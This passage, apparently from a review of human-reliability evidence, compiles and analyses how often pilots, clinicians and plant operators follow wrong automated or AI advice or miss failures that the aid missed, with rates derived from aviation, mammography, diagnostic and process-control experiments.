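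A stall is a consequence and not itself a commission error. Some pilots might follow the wrong advice and still recover, and others might reject it and stall anyway. Suppose that those who rejected the advice stalled as often as pilots without an aid, 30% of the time. Even if everyone who followed it stalled, at least 84% must have followed it to produce a stall rate of 0.89:

0.59 / 0.70 = 0.84

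The true figure would be lower if rejecting the advice used up time and made a stall more likely. If the risk model already has an event for "aircraft stalls, given a wrong icing diagnosis", the analyst can use 0.89 and does not need the share who followed the advice.

Sarter and Schroeder compared a status display, which told pilots where the ice was, with a command display, which told them what to do. When the information was wrong, the command display did more harm. John McGuirl and Sarter did not reproduce this difference in a later icing experiment, published in 2006. On this evidence, an analyst has little reason to assign different commission HEPs to status and command displays. There is stronger evidence that wrong information greatly harms pilots' performance than that the type of display matters.

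### When advice is poor but not plainly wrong

Planning a route around a storm often has no clear right answer, unlike responding to a false engine fire. Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, studied 30 pilots who each used one of three versions of a planning program. The first let pilots sketch a route and see its consequences. The second could also search for routes that met limits the pilot set, such as a maximum level of turbulence. The third also suggested a route unprompted.

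The experiment included situations that the program's designers had not fully anticipated and in which it made poor recommendations. Pilots who saw the recommendation were more likely to choose it and explored fewer alternatives. *Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for enroute flight planning* describes an identical experiment with 27 airline dispatchers, who plan routes from the ground.

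These studies resemble many uses of AI more closely than the engine-fire experiment does, because the person has time to think and the advice is plausible. But it is harder to derive an HEP from them, because a poor route may burn more fuel or pass closer to a storm without causing an accident. The analyst must decide how poor a route has to be before choosing it counts as a failure.

In *Investigating Flight Crew Recovery Capabilities from System Failures*, Mohrmann, Lemmers and Stoop (2014) put 20 active Airbus A330 pilots into ten two-person crews on a simulated Atlantic crossing. Failures in the automated fuel-management system obscured a fuel leak of 1.5 kilograms per second. The crews had to diagnose the leak and choose an airport. Each session ended when the crew announced its plan, and Mohrmann and colleagues then calculated how much fuel the crew would have had on landing.

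Projected fuel at landing ranged from about 4,470 kilograms to a shortfall of 500, so one crew would have run out before reaching the airport. Two others would have landed with 512 and 410 kilograms, enough for roughly another 30 to 70 nautical miles at the crews' rates of fuel use. The failure rate is one in ten if failure means running out of fuel (exact interval 0.003 to 0.45) and three in ten if it means landing with less than 600 kilograms (0.07 to 0.65).

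Both figures are best read as the probability that the whole recovery fails in one difficult scenario, not as pure commission HEPs. Mohrmann and colleagues observed what they call "checklist bias", in which crews assumed that the procedures would resolve the problem, even though carrying them out changed the aircraft's configuration and made the leak harder to understand. Some crews also waited for further warnings from automation that had already failed. But crews also differed in how well they understood the fuel system and how quickly they chose an airport, and no group flew the same leak with working automation.

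### What a second crew member adds

Most airline cockpits have two pilots, but the 1998 experiment tested pilots alone. If two pilots checked the instruments independently, the crew would miss a failure only when both missed it. An individual human error probability of 0.50 would then become 0.25 for the crew.

Skitka tested the idea with 144 students, 48 working alone and the rest in 48 pairs. The aid failed as many times per session as in the earlier student experiment. In each pair, one student did the tracking and pressed all the buttons. The other helped monitor the displays while working through up to 75 multiplication problems, which stood in for a copilot's other duties.

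Across all conditions, participants missed an average of 1.85 of the six unannounced events (a rate of 0.31) and followed 3.25 of the six wrong directives (0.54). Having a second person had no significant effect on either rate. For omissions, the experiment was large enough to rule out fully independent checking, but not a modest benefit from the second person. If pairs had checked independently, an overall rate of 0.31 would require a miss rate of about 0.43 for people alone and 0.19 for pairs. That gap is about 1.5 events per session, or four times its standard error, so the analysis would almost certainly have detected it.

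The copilots' arithmetic may explain part of the result, and students lack the cross-checking training that airline pilots receive. A parallel NASA study, published in 2001, used professional pilots in two-person crews. Automation bias persisted, and crew members again remembered signs of an engine fire that had not appeared. Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review describes this study as a comparison between crews and single pilots, but Skitka, one of the researchers, reports that it had only two-person crews and no solo control group. The study is therefore evidence that a second pilot does not eliminate the errors, but it cannot be used to estimate how much a second pilot reduces them.

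This is a reason not to square the single-pilot HEP in a risk model. Without data on crews, the single-pilot HEP is the safer starting point, and any reduction for the second pilot needs its own justification, such as a separate source of information that the second pilot must check.

### Drone operators and new AI aids

Drone operators depend on aids more than pilots do in some respects, because they cannot feel the aircraft move or look out of its windows. In a simulation of drone control published in 2006, Stephen Dixon and Christopher Wickens found that operators whose alerts often missed faults watched the underlying gauges more closely, and their other tasks suffered. An omission HEP measured with an aid that rarely misses faults may therefore be too high for one that misses them often.

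In *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors*, Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026) studied people using an imperfect aid for avoiding collisions between drones. They examined how the kind of error the aid tended to make affected people's trust in it and dependence on it. An analyst must separate missed threats from false warnings before taking an HEP from the results, especially because frequent false warnings can lead operators to ignore correct ones.

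Estimates for wrong target and route cues need evidence other than the 100% rate from the fire warning. A drone operator who has several minutes to consider a poor route is more like Layton's pilots than the pilots who faced that warning. An operator who must confirm a target within seconds has less chance to look for contradictory information, but has not memorized an instruction to accept the cue.

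Smith, Roth and colleagues (2025), in *Human Factors Guidance for the Integration of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, advise the US Federal Aviation Administration on AI tools that issue alerts, help diagnose faults and recommend plans for resolving conflicts. The older flight-planning and icing experiments tested aids with similar functions, so they are a reasonable source of initial estimates. But those aids mostly gave a warning, a diagnosis or a plan without giving reasons for it. An AI assistant's explanations could make its mistakes easier to spot or more convincing. Estimating the commission HEP for such an assistant therefore requires showing controllers wrong advice together with the explanations they would see in service.

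## How often clinicians follow wrong AI suggestions or miss what the aid missed

Radiologists expect to read dozens of images in a row, so medical researchers can include a dozen wrong suggestions in a session without arousing much suspicion. Many researchers also have clinicians read the same cases without the aid. Medical studies therefore offer more opportunities for error per person, and more unaided baselines, than the aviation experiments. The error rates still range from under 0.2 to about 0.8, partly because researchers counted different things as errors and partly because some cases mislead clinicians with or without an aid.

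### Wrong categories on mammograms

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists grade 50 mammograms using BI-RADS, the standard categories for how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each mammogram came with a category that the radiologists believed an AI had suggested. The suggestion was correct for the first ten mammograms, which gave the radiologists reason to trust it, and wrong for 12 of the other 40.

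In every experience group, far fewer answers were correct when the suggestion was wrong. The drop in accuracy is not an adoption rate, as the inexperienced readers' figures showed earlier, but the accuracies do set limits on one. If f is the share of answers that match the wrong suggestion, and p is the share of the remaining answers that are correct, then

accuracy after a wrong suggestion = (1 − f) × p

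f = 1 − accuracy / p

The published accuracies do not determine p, so the table gives f for three possible values.

| Experience | Accuracy, right suggestion | Accuracy, wrong suggestion | f if p = 1 | f if p = 0.8 | f if p = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.59 |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 0.55 | 0.43 | 0.24 |

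Inexperienced readers adopted most of the wrong suggestions under any of these assumptions. For very experienced readers, the rate could range from one in four to more than half, depending on the assumption.

Inexperienced readers were also the most likely to follow a category that was too high. They averaged 4.0 on the researchers' score for this bias, compared with 2.4 for moderately experienced readers and 1.2 for very experienced readers. A risk model needs separate failure events for categories that are too high and too low, because the first leads to needless tests and the second can delay treatment.

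In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a study of residents in breast imaging, researchers scored the residents' choice of category separately from the management decision that followed. In 19.4% of the cases where residents chose the right category despite a wrong AI estimate, they still changed the patient's management to fit the estimate. An HEP based on the category alone would count these cases as successes.

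AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a 2026 study with lower rates. Filippo Pesapane and colleagues had six breast radiologists read 200 examinations and shifted 30% of the AI's recommendations by one category. When the radiologists saw the AI's advice first, they followed it in 65 of 180 altered cases (36%). When they saw it after their own reading, they changed a correct answer to the AI's wrong one in 61 of 180 (34%). The second figure understates how often they abandoned a correct answer, because the 180 cases include some that they had already misread. If 86% of the first readings were correct, as in the unaided readings of the unaltered cases, the rate is about 39%.

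Heatmaps showing which parts of the image had influenced the AI cut both rates to about 17%. This reduction may not occur with real AI errors. The radiologists saw the heatmaps on their third pass through the same examinations, so practice may have helped them. The heatmaps may also have revealed which categories were false, since the researchers had altered the AI's recommendation but probably not the image analysis behind the heatmap.

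Heatmaps did not help in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, which used real rather than simulated AI errors. The AI got nine of the 21 examinations wrong, and each of the 94 student and qualified radiographers received three of the 21. On the nine that the AI got wrong, average accuracy was 62.3% before any feedback, 58.8% after the heatmap and 57.5% after the AI's verdict. Participants could answer only "pathology" or "no pathology", so every wrong answer on these examinations agreed with the AI. The commission rate was about 0.43, compared with a baseline of 0.38. The comparison is loose because participants judged single images before the feedback and whole examinations after the verdict.

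In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms in 20 brain scans, with and without AI. The cases were harder for novices than for experts. On ten scans, the AI marked something harmless, such as a funnel-shaped widening where a small artery branches off. Inexperienced readers scored these scans above the lowest level of suspicion in 11 of 30 readings without the AI and 23 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 11 of 30 readings both with and without the AI.

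### Earlier experiments and reviews

Many electrocardiographs print an interpretation beside the heart trace, and it is sometimes wrong. In a 2003 experiment by Tsai, Fridsma and Gatti, doctors interpreted 57% of findings correctly without the machine's wrong interpretation and 48% with it. Their error rate rose from 0.43 to 0.52, a ratio of 1.2. In 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues gave clinicians written cases with advice from a deliberately biased AI. Accuracy fell 11.3 percentage points from a baseline of 73%, so the error rate rose from 0.27 to 0.38, a ratio of 1.4.

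In Lyell's experiment with medical students, described earlier, the error rate with false prescribing alerts was almost nine times the rate without them, because the students seldom withheld a safe drug without an alert. Rosbach and colleagues cite a 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera in which wrong decision support made an incorrect clinical judgment 26% more likely. A ratio of 1.26 fits the electrocardiogram result well but would badly underestimate the effect of the false prescribing alerts.

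An older review, by Goddard and colleagues in 2012, is the source of the 6% to 11% range for negative consultations. Rosbach and colleagues trace it to five studies, mostly of decisions that did not involve images. The rate per case depends on how often the aid was wrong:

negative consultations per case = q × (1 − u) × n

where q is the failure prevalence, u is the unaided error rate on the cases the aid gets wrong, and n is the probability that a person with the right answer switches. Suppose u is 0.3. If the aid is wrong on a quarter of cases, the published range means that n is between 0.34 and 0.63. If it is wrong on half of them, n is between 0.17 and 0.31.

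The same formula gives a rough lower bound on n in Rosbach's own experiment with pathologists. The software detected cells accurately on about half of the images. If its estimate was on the wrong side of the 25% threshold for no more than half of the images, the 7% rate of negative consultations means that n was at least 0.14. A time limit did not make negative consultations more frequent, but it left the resulting answers further from the true values. An HEP based on the threshold would therefore not change under time pressure, although the harm from each error might.

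### Diagnosis with a language model

A mammography aid displays its suggestion whether or not the radiologist wants it, but doctors usually choose whether to ask a language model. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomized trial in which 44 physicians, who had completed 20 hours of AI-literacy training, could choose whether to consult a model's suggestions on six written cases. For half of the cases, one group's suggestions contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, that group reasoned less accurately than the group with unmodified suggestions.

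The trial compares overall performance, so its result needs two adjustments before it can serve as an HEP. Both groups had unmodified advice on three of the six cases, so a fall of, say, 10 points in the average score would mean a fall of about 20 points on the cases with errors. Voluntary use also splits the probability in two:

P(wrong answer | model is wrong) = c × a + (1 − c) × u

Here c is the share of physicians who consult the model, a is their error rate after doing so, and u is the error rate of those who do not. A hospital where physicians consult the model on every patient would have a higher c than the trial, and could have a higher HEP even if its physicians judged the advice as well as those in the trial did.

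In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) measured what doctors would have done without an AI assistant's advice. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with virtual patients whose conditions were hard to diagnose. The assistant, built on GPT-4o, listened to every consultation and produced suggestions, but it displayed them in only 140 consultations, which the researchers chose at random. In the other 120, the researchers could count how often doctors reached the assistant's wrong diagnosis without seeing it.

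| Doctor's first diagnosis when the AI was wrong | AI hidden | AI shown |
|---|---|---|
| Same wrong diagnosis as the AI | 19 of 47 (40%) | 29 of 51 (57%) |
| Correct | 14 of 47 (30%) | 6 of 51 (12%) |
| Wrong in some other way | 14 of 47 (30%) | 16 of 51 (31%) |

The first row is the published result, and the others are calculated from the study's totals for correct first diagnoses. Without the comparison group, in which the suggestions were hidden, all 57% might have been attributed to automation bias. The adjusted difference between the groups was 17 percentage points, with an interval from −3 to 37, so the trial does not firmly establish that showing the wrong suggestion had an effect. The drop in correct diagnoses from 30% to 12% makes an effect more likely, but 98 consultations spread over 13 doctors and 40 cases are weak evidence.

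Here too, the HEP depends on how the failure event is defined. It is 0.57 for "doctor adopts the AI's wrong diagnosis" and 0.88 for "doctor's first diagnosis is wrong, given that the AI's is wrong". The second applies if any wrong diagnosis would delay treatment, and its baseline is 0.70.

Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) ran a larger experiment, reported in *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*. The 68 participants, 59 of them nurses, each judged 21 short cases with a diagnosis and recommendation from a language model. Eleven of the recommendations were deliberately wrong. Participants accepted half of the wrong recommendations (374 of 748), compared with 568 of 680 correct ones. For half of the participants, the screen moved on after 45 seconds, and the researchers counted missing answers as rejections. Excluding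 missing answers raises the acceptance rate for wrong recommendations only to 52%.

Participants learned after each case whether the recommendation had been right, and they gained or lost points accordingly. The first wrong recommendation followed four correct ones, and 28 of 68 participants (41%) accepted it. Participants accepted 51% of the later wrong ones. The errors occurred on different cases, so the first may simply have been easier to spot. Still, repeated feedback that the AI was often wrong did not bring the acceptance rate down.

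These figures are weak evidence of how often doctors would accept the same advice. Participants came from a paid online panel, nobody checked their credentials, and the task did not test whether they could make the diagnosis themselves. The study had no unaided group, so some of the 50% may reflect cases that participants could not judge at all.

### When clinicians resisted wrong advice

Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) observed much lower rates in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*. They placed 38 intensive care physicians in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a patient chart, and an experimenter playing the nurse. For each of six patients with sepsis, a physician first prescribed doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure, then saw doses that supposedly came from an AI. Two of the six recommendations were dangerous. Physicians said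 they would stop 83% of the 76 dangerous recommendations if a machine were about to administer them, which leaves about 13 errors, a rate of 0.17. The rate falls to 0.08 if requests for a senior opinion also count as catches.

Several features of the experiment kept these rates low. The dangerous doses were extreme, the physicians had no time limit, and the experimenters asked them outright whether they would stop the AI. The researchers warn that their definition of "unsafe" may overstate how often physicians would intervene. The physicians were also skeptical of safe recommendations and would have stopped 29% of them.

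A physician can stop the AI's dose and still be influenced by it when prescribing. Festor and colleagues measured how far physicians moved from their own first dose toward the AI's, and found that this shift did not differ significantly between safe and unsafe recommendations. The rate of 0.17 therefore suits a system that delivers the AI's dose unless someone intervenes. For a system that only advises, the failure event would be a dangerous dose in the physician's final prescription.

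Choudhury and colleagues describe a 2025 study in which Küper and colleagues tested 223 dermatologists on images of skin. The dermatologists also relied mostly on their own judgment, though they relied more on correct AI advice than on incorrect advice. Recognizing skin conditions by sight is central to a dermatologist's training, while many of Choudhury's nurses were judging diagnoses they would not normally make.

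Clinicians may not be especially gullible toward machines. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether it was labeled as coming from an AI or from a human expert.

### Cancers that the software did not mark

Omission errors in medicine are easiest to study in mammography, because software that marks suspicious spots leaves some cancers unmarked. In 2004 Eugenio Alberdi and colleagues found that readers missed 54% of these unmarked cancers without the software and 79% with it. For cancers in images where the software marked the wrong place, readers missed 34% without it and 47% with it. Using the software therefore raised the miss rate by 25 percentage points when it left the cancer unmarked and by 13 when it marked the wrong place. Kunar and Watson's participants, by contrast, missed the most masses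 when the box was misplaced, so there may be no general rule for which failure is worse.

Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with a current AI system in *Automation bias in action*. Ten readers from the British breast screening program, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases alone and again six weeks later with the AI. The cases included 40 cancers, 14 of which the AI had missed. Median sensitivity on those 14 fell from 71% alone to 39% with the AI. The omission rate was therefore 0.61, about twice the baseline of 0.29.

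Eye tracking showed that, on the cancers the AI missed, readers made 0.44 fixations per second with the AI and 0.47 without it, a drop of about 6%. A drop that small can hardly explain twice as many misses, unless the lost fixations were the ones that would have landed on the tumor. More likely, readers often looked at the tumor and judged it harmless, perhaps because the AI had not marked it.

The results for healthy women complicate this explanation. In 14 cases where the AI had marked healthy tissue, specificity rose from 21% without the AI to 39% with it, meaning readers wrongly recalled fewer women when they used it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows one such case, in which six of the ten readers marked a false alarm when working alone and two did with the AI. The AI had scored its prompts on that image at 35% or lower, which may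 have reassured the readers.

Alternatively, the readers may have recalled fewer women overall in the second round, which would also make them miss more cancers, including ones the AI had marked. The absence of AI marks would then account for less than the full 32-point drop. Comparing the change in detection for marked and unmarked cancers would help separate the two explanations.

The excess was 29 points for Lyell's students, who had to spot a dangerous drug rather than read images. That is close to the 25 and 32 points in the two mammography studies, even though the baselines range from 0.29 to 0.54.

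### Evidence from screening programs

Records from a screening program can set limits on how often errors occur, even though the program cannot introduce errors deliberately. The Swedish MASAI trial randomized 105,934 women to screening with AI support or to standard reading by two radiologists. If radiologists overlooked many cancers because the AI did not flag them, more cancers should surface between screening rounds. *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the rate of these interval cancers as 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). Screening detected 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without.

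This is good evidence about the whole screening process, but it says little about the omission HEP. Because 19.5% of cancers in the AI group went undetected,

P(AI silent | cancer) × HEP(omission) ≤ 0.195

If the AI missed 30% of cancers, the HEP was at most 0.65. If it missed fewer than 19.5%, even an HEP of 1 would fit the data. So AI support can improve a program even if radiologists miss nearly every cancer that the AI misses.

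Another Swedish trial, ScreenTrustCAD, offers evidence on commission errors. Two radiologists and an AI, acting as an independent third reader, read the mammograms of about 55,000 women. DOTmed reports that clinicians recalled 4.6% of the women flagged only by the AI and 14.2% of those flagged by only one radiologist. Since fewer than one screened woman in 100 has breast cancer, most flags from the AI alone were presumably false alarms, and clinicians must have rejected the great majority of them. The researchers, quoted in AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?*, described a "differential reliance" that may reduce the AI's benefit to screening programs.

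A commission rate of around 5% is far below any rate in the laboratory studies. It applies when two radiologists have already looked and neither has seen a problem, so it is a poor guide for a radiologist who reads alone with the AI's marks on the screen.

Field data can also show how often an aid creates opportunities for clinicians to make these errors. *Augmentation or erosion?* recounts how one hospital system checked a widely used sepsis warning model against 38,455 hospital stays. The model missed two-thirds of sepsis episodes, and 88% of its alerts were false. A risk model can use these figures to represent the aid's failures, but how clinicians responded to the missed episodes remains unknown.

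### The rates side by side

The table includes only rates calculated from occasions when the aid was wrong, so it omits negative consultations per case. For omissions, failure prevalence is the share of real events that the aid missed. Dashes mark missing figures.

| Study and error | Rate | Opportunities | Unaided baseline | Failure prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Commission** | | | | |
| Dratsch and colleagues, wrong category, inexperienced | at most 0.80 | 12 per reader | – | 12 of 40 |
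| Dratsch and colleagues, wrong category, very experienced | at most 0.55 | 12 per reader | – | 12 of 40 |
| Pesapane and colleagues, advice first | 0.36 | 180 | – | 30% |
| *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, inexperienced | 0.77 | 30 | 0.37 | 10 of 20 |
| *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* | 0.43 | 92 | 0.38 | 9 of 21 |
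| Cusacovich and colleagues, same wrong diagnosis | 0.57 | 51 | 0.40 | 51 of 140 |
| Choudhury and colleagues, wrong recommendation accepted | 0.50 | 748 | – | 11 of 21 |
| Festor and colleagues, dangerous dose not stopped | 0.17 | 76 | – | 2 of 6 |
| Taib and colleagues, healthy woman recalled | 0.61 | 140 | 0.79 | 14 of 20 |
| Lyell and colleagues, safe drug withheld | 0.64 | – | 0.07 | – |
| **Omission** | | | | |
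| Taib and colleagues, unmarked cancer | 0.61 | 140 | 0.29 | 14 of 40 |
| Alberdi and colleagues, unmarked cancer | 0.79 | – | 0.54 | – |
| Alberdi and colleagues, misplaced prompt | 0.47 | – | 0.34 | – |
| Lyell and colleagues, unflagged prescribing error | 0.78 | – | 0.49 | – |

Nearly all of these aids failed far more often than an aid in service would, which may itself have changed how clinicians treated them.

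### Why the rates differ

Much of the variation in the raw rates comes from differences in case difficulty. Cusacovich's doctors and the radiographers had high error rates partly because they often reached the same wrong answer unaided. With commission errors like following the false prescribing alert, almost no one makes the error unaided, so nearly all of the error rate is due to the aid.

People also gain more from the aid on harder cases, though the evidence for this is weak. Cusacovich and colleagues found that the assistant improved accuracy by 44 points on the hardest quarter of cases and reduced it by 8 points on the easiest. But they ranked difficulty by how well the unaided doctors did, so a case on which those doctors did badly by chance would land in the hardest quarter. The aided doctors would probably have done better on such a case even if the assistant had contributed nothing.

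Whether clinicians see the AI's advice before or after forming their own answer seems to matter less than many recommendations assume. Designers often propose that clinicians commit to an answer first. Physicians in the intensive care study did so and resisted most of the dangerous advice, but that advice was unusually easy to recognize as dangerous. Pesapane's study is a better test because the same radiologists worked in both orders, and their rates differed by only about two points. The two rates are not quite comparable, since one includes every case in which the radiologist followed the AI and the other includes only reversals of a correct reading. This evidence is too weak to justify lowering a commission HEP when clinicians answer first.

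How easily a clinician can check a suggestion fits more of the pattern. An intensive care physician can recognize a tenfold overdose from the number alone. Festor's eye tracking supports this account. Physicians looked at unsafe recommendations 37% more than at safe ones, but they did not go back to the patient's chart or monitor any more often. Checking a BI-RADS category or a diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as arriving at one, so a clinician who is unsure of the answer will also have trouble judging the suggestion. The harmless widening that the AI marked as an aneurysm misled novices but not experts, probably because the experts knew what it was.

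A missing prompt is harder to check than a wrong one because the reader has to search the whole image again, which is the work the aid was supposed to reduce. AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo* describes a Dutch eye-tracking study in which radiologists with AI support spent more time on the areas the AI flagged and less on the rest of the breast. This makes reading more efficient when the AI has marked the cancer, but leaves less time to find one it has missed.

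## Missed failures and wrong diagnoses in process-control and multitask experiments

Pilots and control-room operators do several tasks at once, unlike radiologists, who usually read one image at a time, so checking an aid leaves them less time for other tasks. Psychologists have used two computer simulations to study the resulting errors. A flight task with automated gauges yields omission rates, and a life-support plant with a diagnostic aid yields mostly commission rates. The plant software also logs every reading a participant opens before acting, so researchers can distinguish participants who did not check the aid from those who checked it and followed it anyway.

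### Catching what an automated monitor misses

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh ran two experiments with 40 people, reported in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (1993). The first appears to be the 24-participant experiment that Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues had already described in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (1992).

Each participant kept a target centered with a joystick, held two fuel tanks at a set level by switching pumps on and off, and was responsible for four temperature and pressure meters, which an automated system also monitored. In every ten-minute block, 16 faults pushed a pointer off the center of its scale. When the system detected a fault, a red light came on and the computer corrected the fault within four seconds. When it failed to detect a fault, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice the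 pointer and press the right key.

For half of the participants, the automation's reliability stayed constant. It caught 14 of the 16 faults in every block for some of them and 9 for the others. For the other half, reliability alternated between these two levels from block to block. Both halves therefore faced an average of 4.5 failures per block.

People whose automation had constant reliability caught only about 33% of the failures, an omission rate of 0.67. People whose automation varied in reliability caught more than 80% after the fourth block, an omission rate below 0.20. The difference emerged after about 20 minutes. It did not come from ability, because both groups had detected faults at similar, high rates when they watched the meters without automation.

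If 12 people worked with constant-reliability automation, they faced a total of 540 failures over the ten automated blocks. If responses from the same person were as strongly correlated as those of Skitka's students (0.24), the 540 failures provide about as much information as 45 independent ones, and the 95% interval around 0.67 runs from about 0.53 to 0.81.

The rate also depends on features of the experiment that a real system may lack. When monitoring was the only task, participants caught failures very efficiently at every level of automation reliability, so 0.67 applies to people who are also doing other tasks. The experimenters told participants to focus on the tracking and fuel tasks, but also told them that the automation was imperfect and that they had to supervise it. The "OK" light stayed on during failures, so the rate may reflect the effect of a false all-clear as well as the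 lack of an alarm.

The experimenters switched the automation off for the last 20 minutes. The constant-reliability group improved but still caught fewer faults than the variable-reliability group. An analyst who measured an unaided baseline right after a long automated session would therefore overestimate the baseline error rate and underestimate how many errors the automation adds.

### Did the participants look too seldom?

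Parasuraman and colleagues presented these results as the first empirical evidence of how complacency affects performance. In 2000 Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected to the label. *Complacency*, an article by the aviation safety consultancy Aerossurance, quotes their complaint that calling behavior complacent "is to blame the operator for failure to detect signals", when poor system design may be at fault.

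A low detection rate is not conclusive by itself, because it can result simply from how often a person looks at the meters. Suppose a person glances at the meters every s seconds, a fault stays visible for T seconds, and any glance during a fault reveals it. If s is at least T, the person catches a share T/s of the faults. When faults last ten seconds, a person who glances every 30 seconds catches 33% of them, and one who glances every 12.5 seconds catches 80%.

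Now let c be what a glance costs the other tasks, L the cost of a missed fault, and λ the number of automation failures per second:

cost per second = c/s + λL(1 − T/s)

More frequent glances lower this cost only if λLT is greater than c. With two failures in ten minutes, looking is worthwhile only if missing a failure is more than 30 times as costly as a glance. With seven failures, the threshold is about nine times. The experimenters did not set these costs, so a participant who caught a third of the failures, or none, may have been making a sensible choice.

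Other results from the same experiment weaken that defense. People whose automation missed seven faults per block had three and a half times as much reason to look as those whose automation missed two, yet their detection rates did not differ significantly. The variable-reliability group also caught far more failures with no significant loss in tracking or fuel management, which suggests that the others could have looked more often without doing much worse on those tasks. But the groups were small, so a modest loss could have gone unnoticed.

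Closer monitoring can reduce performance on other tasks. Onnasch, Ruff and Manzey (2014), in *Operators' Adaptation to Imperfect Automation*, tracked the eyes of 65 students in a newer version of the simulation, with alarms that caught between 69% and 94% of faults. In every alarm group, student and alarm together did better than students without an alarm. But students with the least reliable alarm devoted more attention to monitoring, and their relative performance on another task declined.

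*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* applies a cost model to published data from a multitask flight simulation. The model's optimal strategy is the same whatever the automation's reliability. Compared with that strategy, people with constant, highly reliable automation monitored inefficiently, which supports Parasuraman's view. But they became more efficient over time, which is hard to reconcile with growing complacency.

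People undersample an automated system if they look at it less often than would minimize their total penalty for missed faults and neglected tasks. Detection rates alone cannot show this, so an experimenter would have to tell participants the penalty for each, give them enough practice to learn how often the automation fails, and record where they look.

The model also shows why an analyst should not apply the rate of 0.67 to a plant where a fault stays on the display for minutes. Someone who glances at the display every 30 seconds would catch two-thirds of faults that last 20 seconds and all faults that last 30 seconds.

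That prediction assumes that people notice a fault whenever they look at it, but they don't always. In 1997 Duley and colleagues superimposed the automated display on one that participants were already watching. Participants were looking at the automated gauges, but the monitoring problem persisted.

### A plant whose readings have to be opened

In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) studied commission errors with AutoCAMS, a simulation in which participants supervise the life-support system of a space capsule. The system normally automatically keeps oxygen, pressure, carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity within range. When a valve or sensor fails, a master alarm comes on. The participant has to identify the fault and order the matching repair, while also logging carbon dioxide every minute and clicking on an icon that appears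 at random.

An aid displays a diagnosis with the alarm. Participants can check it against tank levels, flow rates and history graphs, but each reading appears only when they click on it and disappears after ten seconds. Manzey and colleagues worked out which steps a person needs to confirm each diagnosis beyond doubt. The simplest faults take two readings. The most complex take two readings plus two control actions, whose effects distinguish one possible fault from another. They measured checking as the share of these steps that a participant completed before ordering the first repair.

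This measure is more direct than a detection rate, but it does not fully answer Moray's objection. It treats checking every diagnosis completely as the standard, but that is the best strategy only if a wrong repair is serious enough to justify the clicks.

### Rates at the first wrong diagnosis

In the first experiment, 56 engineering students trained for a day and passed a test on the plant's faults. Forty-two then worked with one of three versions of the aid, and 14 worked without one. The experimenters warned the aided students that the aid was not perfect and told them to check each diagnosis. The aid diagnosed 18 faults correctly during the experiment and then misdiagnosed one.

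A second experiment, with 88 students, used only the most automated aid, which carried out the repair once the student confirmed the diagnosis. For half the students, the wrong diagnosis was the first wrong one they had seen. It came after either five or 20 correct ones.

| Condition | Followed the wrong diagnosis | Rate | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First experiment** | | | |
| Aid gives a diagnosis | 6 of 14 | 0.43 | 0.18 to 0.71 |
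| Aid also lists the actions to take | 7 of 14 | 0.50 | 0.23 to 0.77 |
| Aid also carries out the actions | 5 of 14 | 0.36 | 0.13 to 0.65 |
| **Second experiment, aid carries out the actions** | | | |
| After 5 correct diagnoses | 6 of 22 | 0.27 | 0.11 to 0.50 |
| After 20 correct diagnoses | 3 of 22 | 0.14 | 0.03 to 0.35 |

The rate is 0.43 for the first experiment with the three aids combined (18 of 42, interval 0.28 to 0.59), and 0.20 for the second with the two groups combined (9 of 44, interval 0.10 to 0.35). Much of the difference could be chance. Students in the second experiment who had already seen one wrong diagnosis followed the next only 4.5% of the time, so all the rates in the table apply to a first failure.

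One of the 14 students without an aid misdiagnosed the critical fault, a baseline of 0.07. The excess in the first experiment is therefore 0.36 and the ratio is 6, but one more error in the unaided group would have cut the ratio to 3.

On ordinary faults, students with an aid ordered the right repair first almost every time, compared with about 91% of the time for students working manually. If these rates stayed the same however reliable the aid was, the aid would reduce wrong first repairs as long as it was right more than about 80% of the time. The true threshold is probably lower, because students whose aid failed that often would soon learn to distrust it.

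Manzey and colleagues report commission rates of 21% and 75% in two earlier studies with the same kind of plant. The 75% comes from *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, in which Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey tested 24 people. Its exact confidence interval runs from 53% to 90%, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference from the 20% in the second experiment. The wrong diagnoses may have differed in how easy they were to recognize as wrong.

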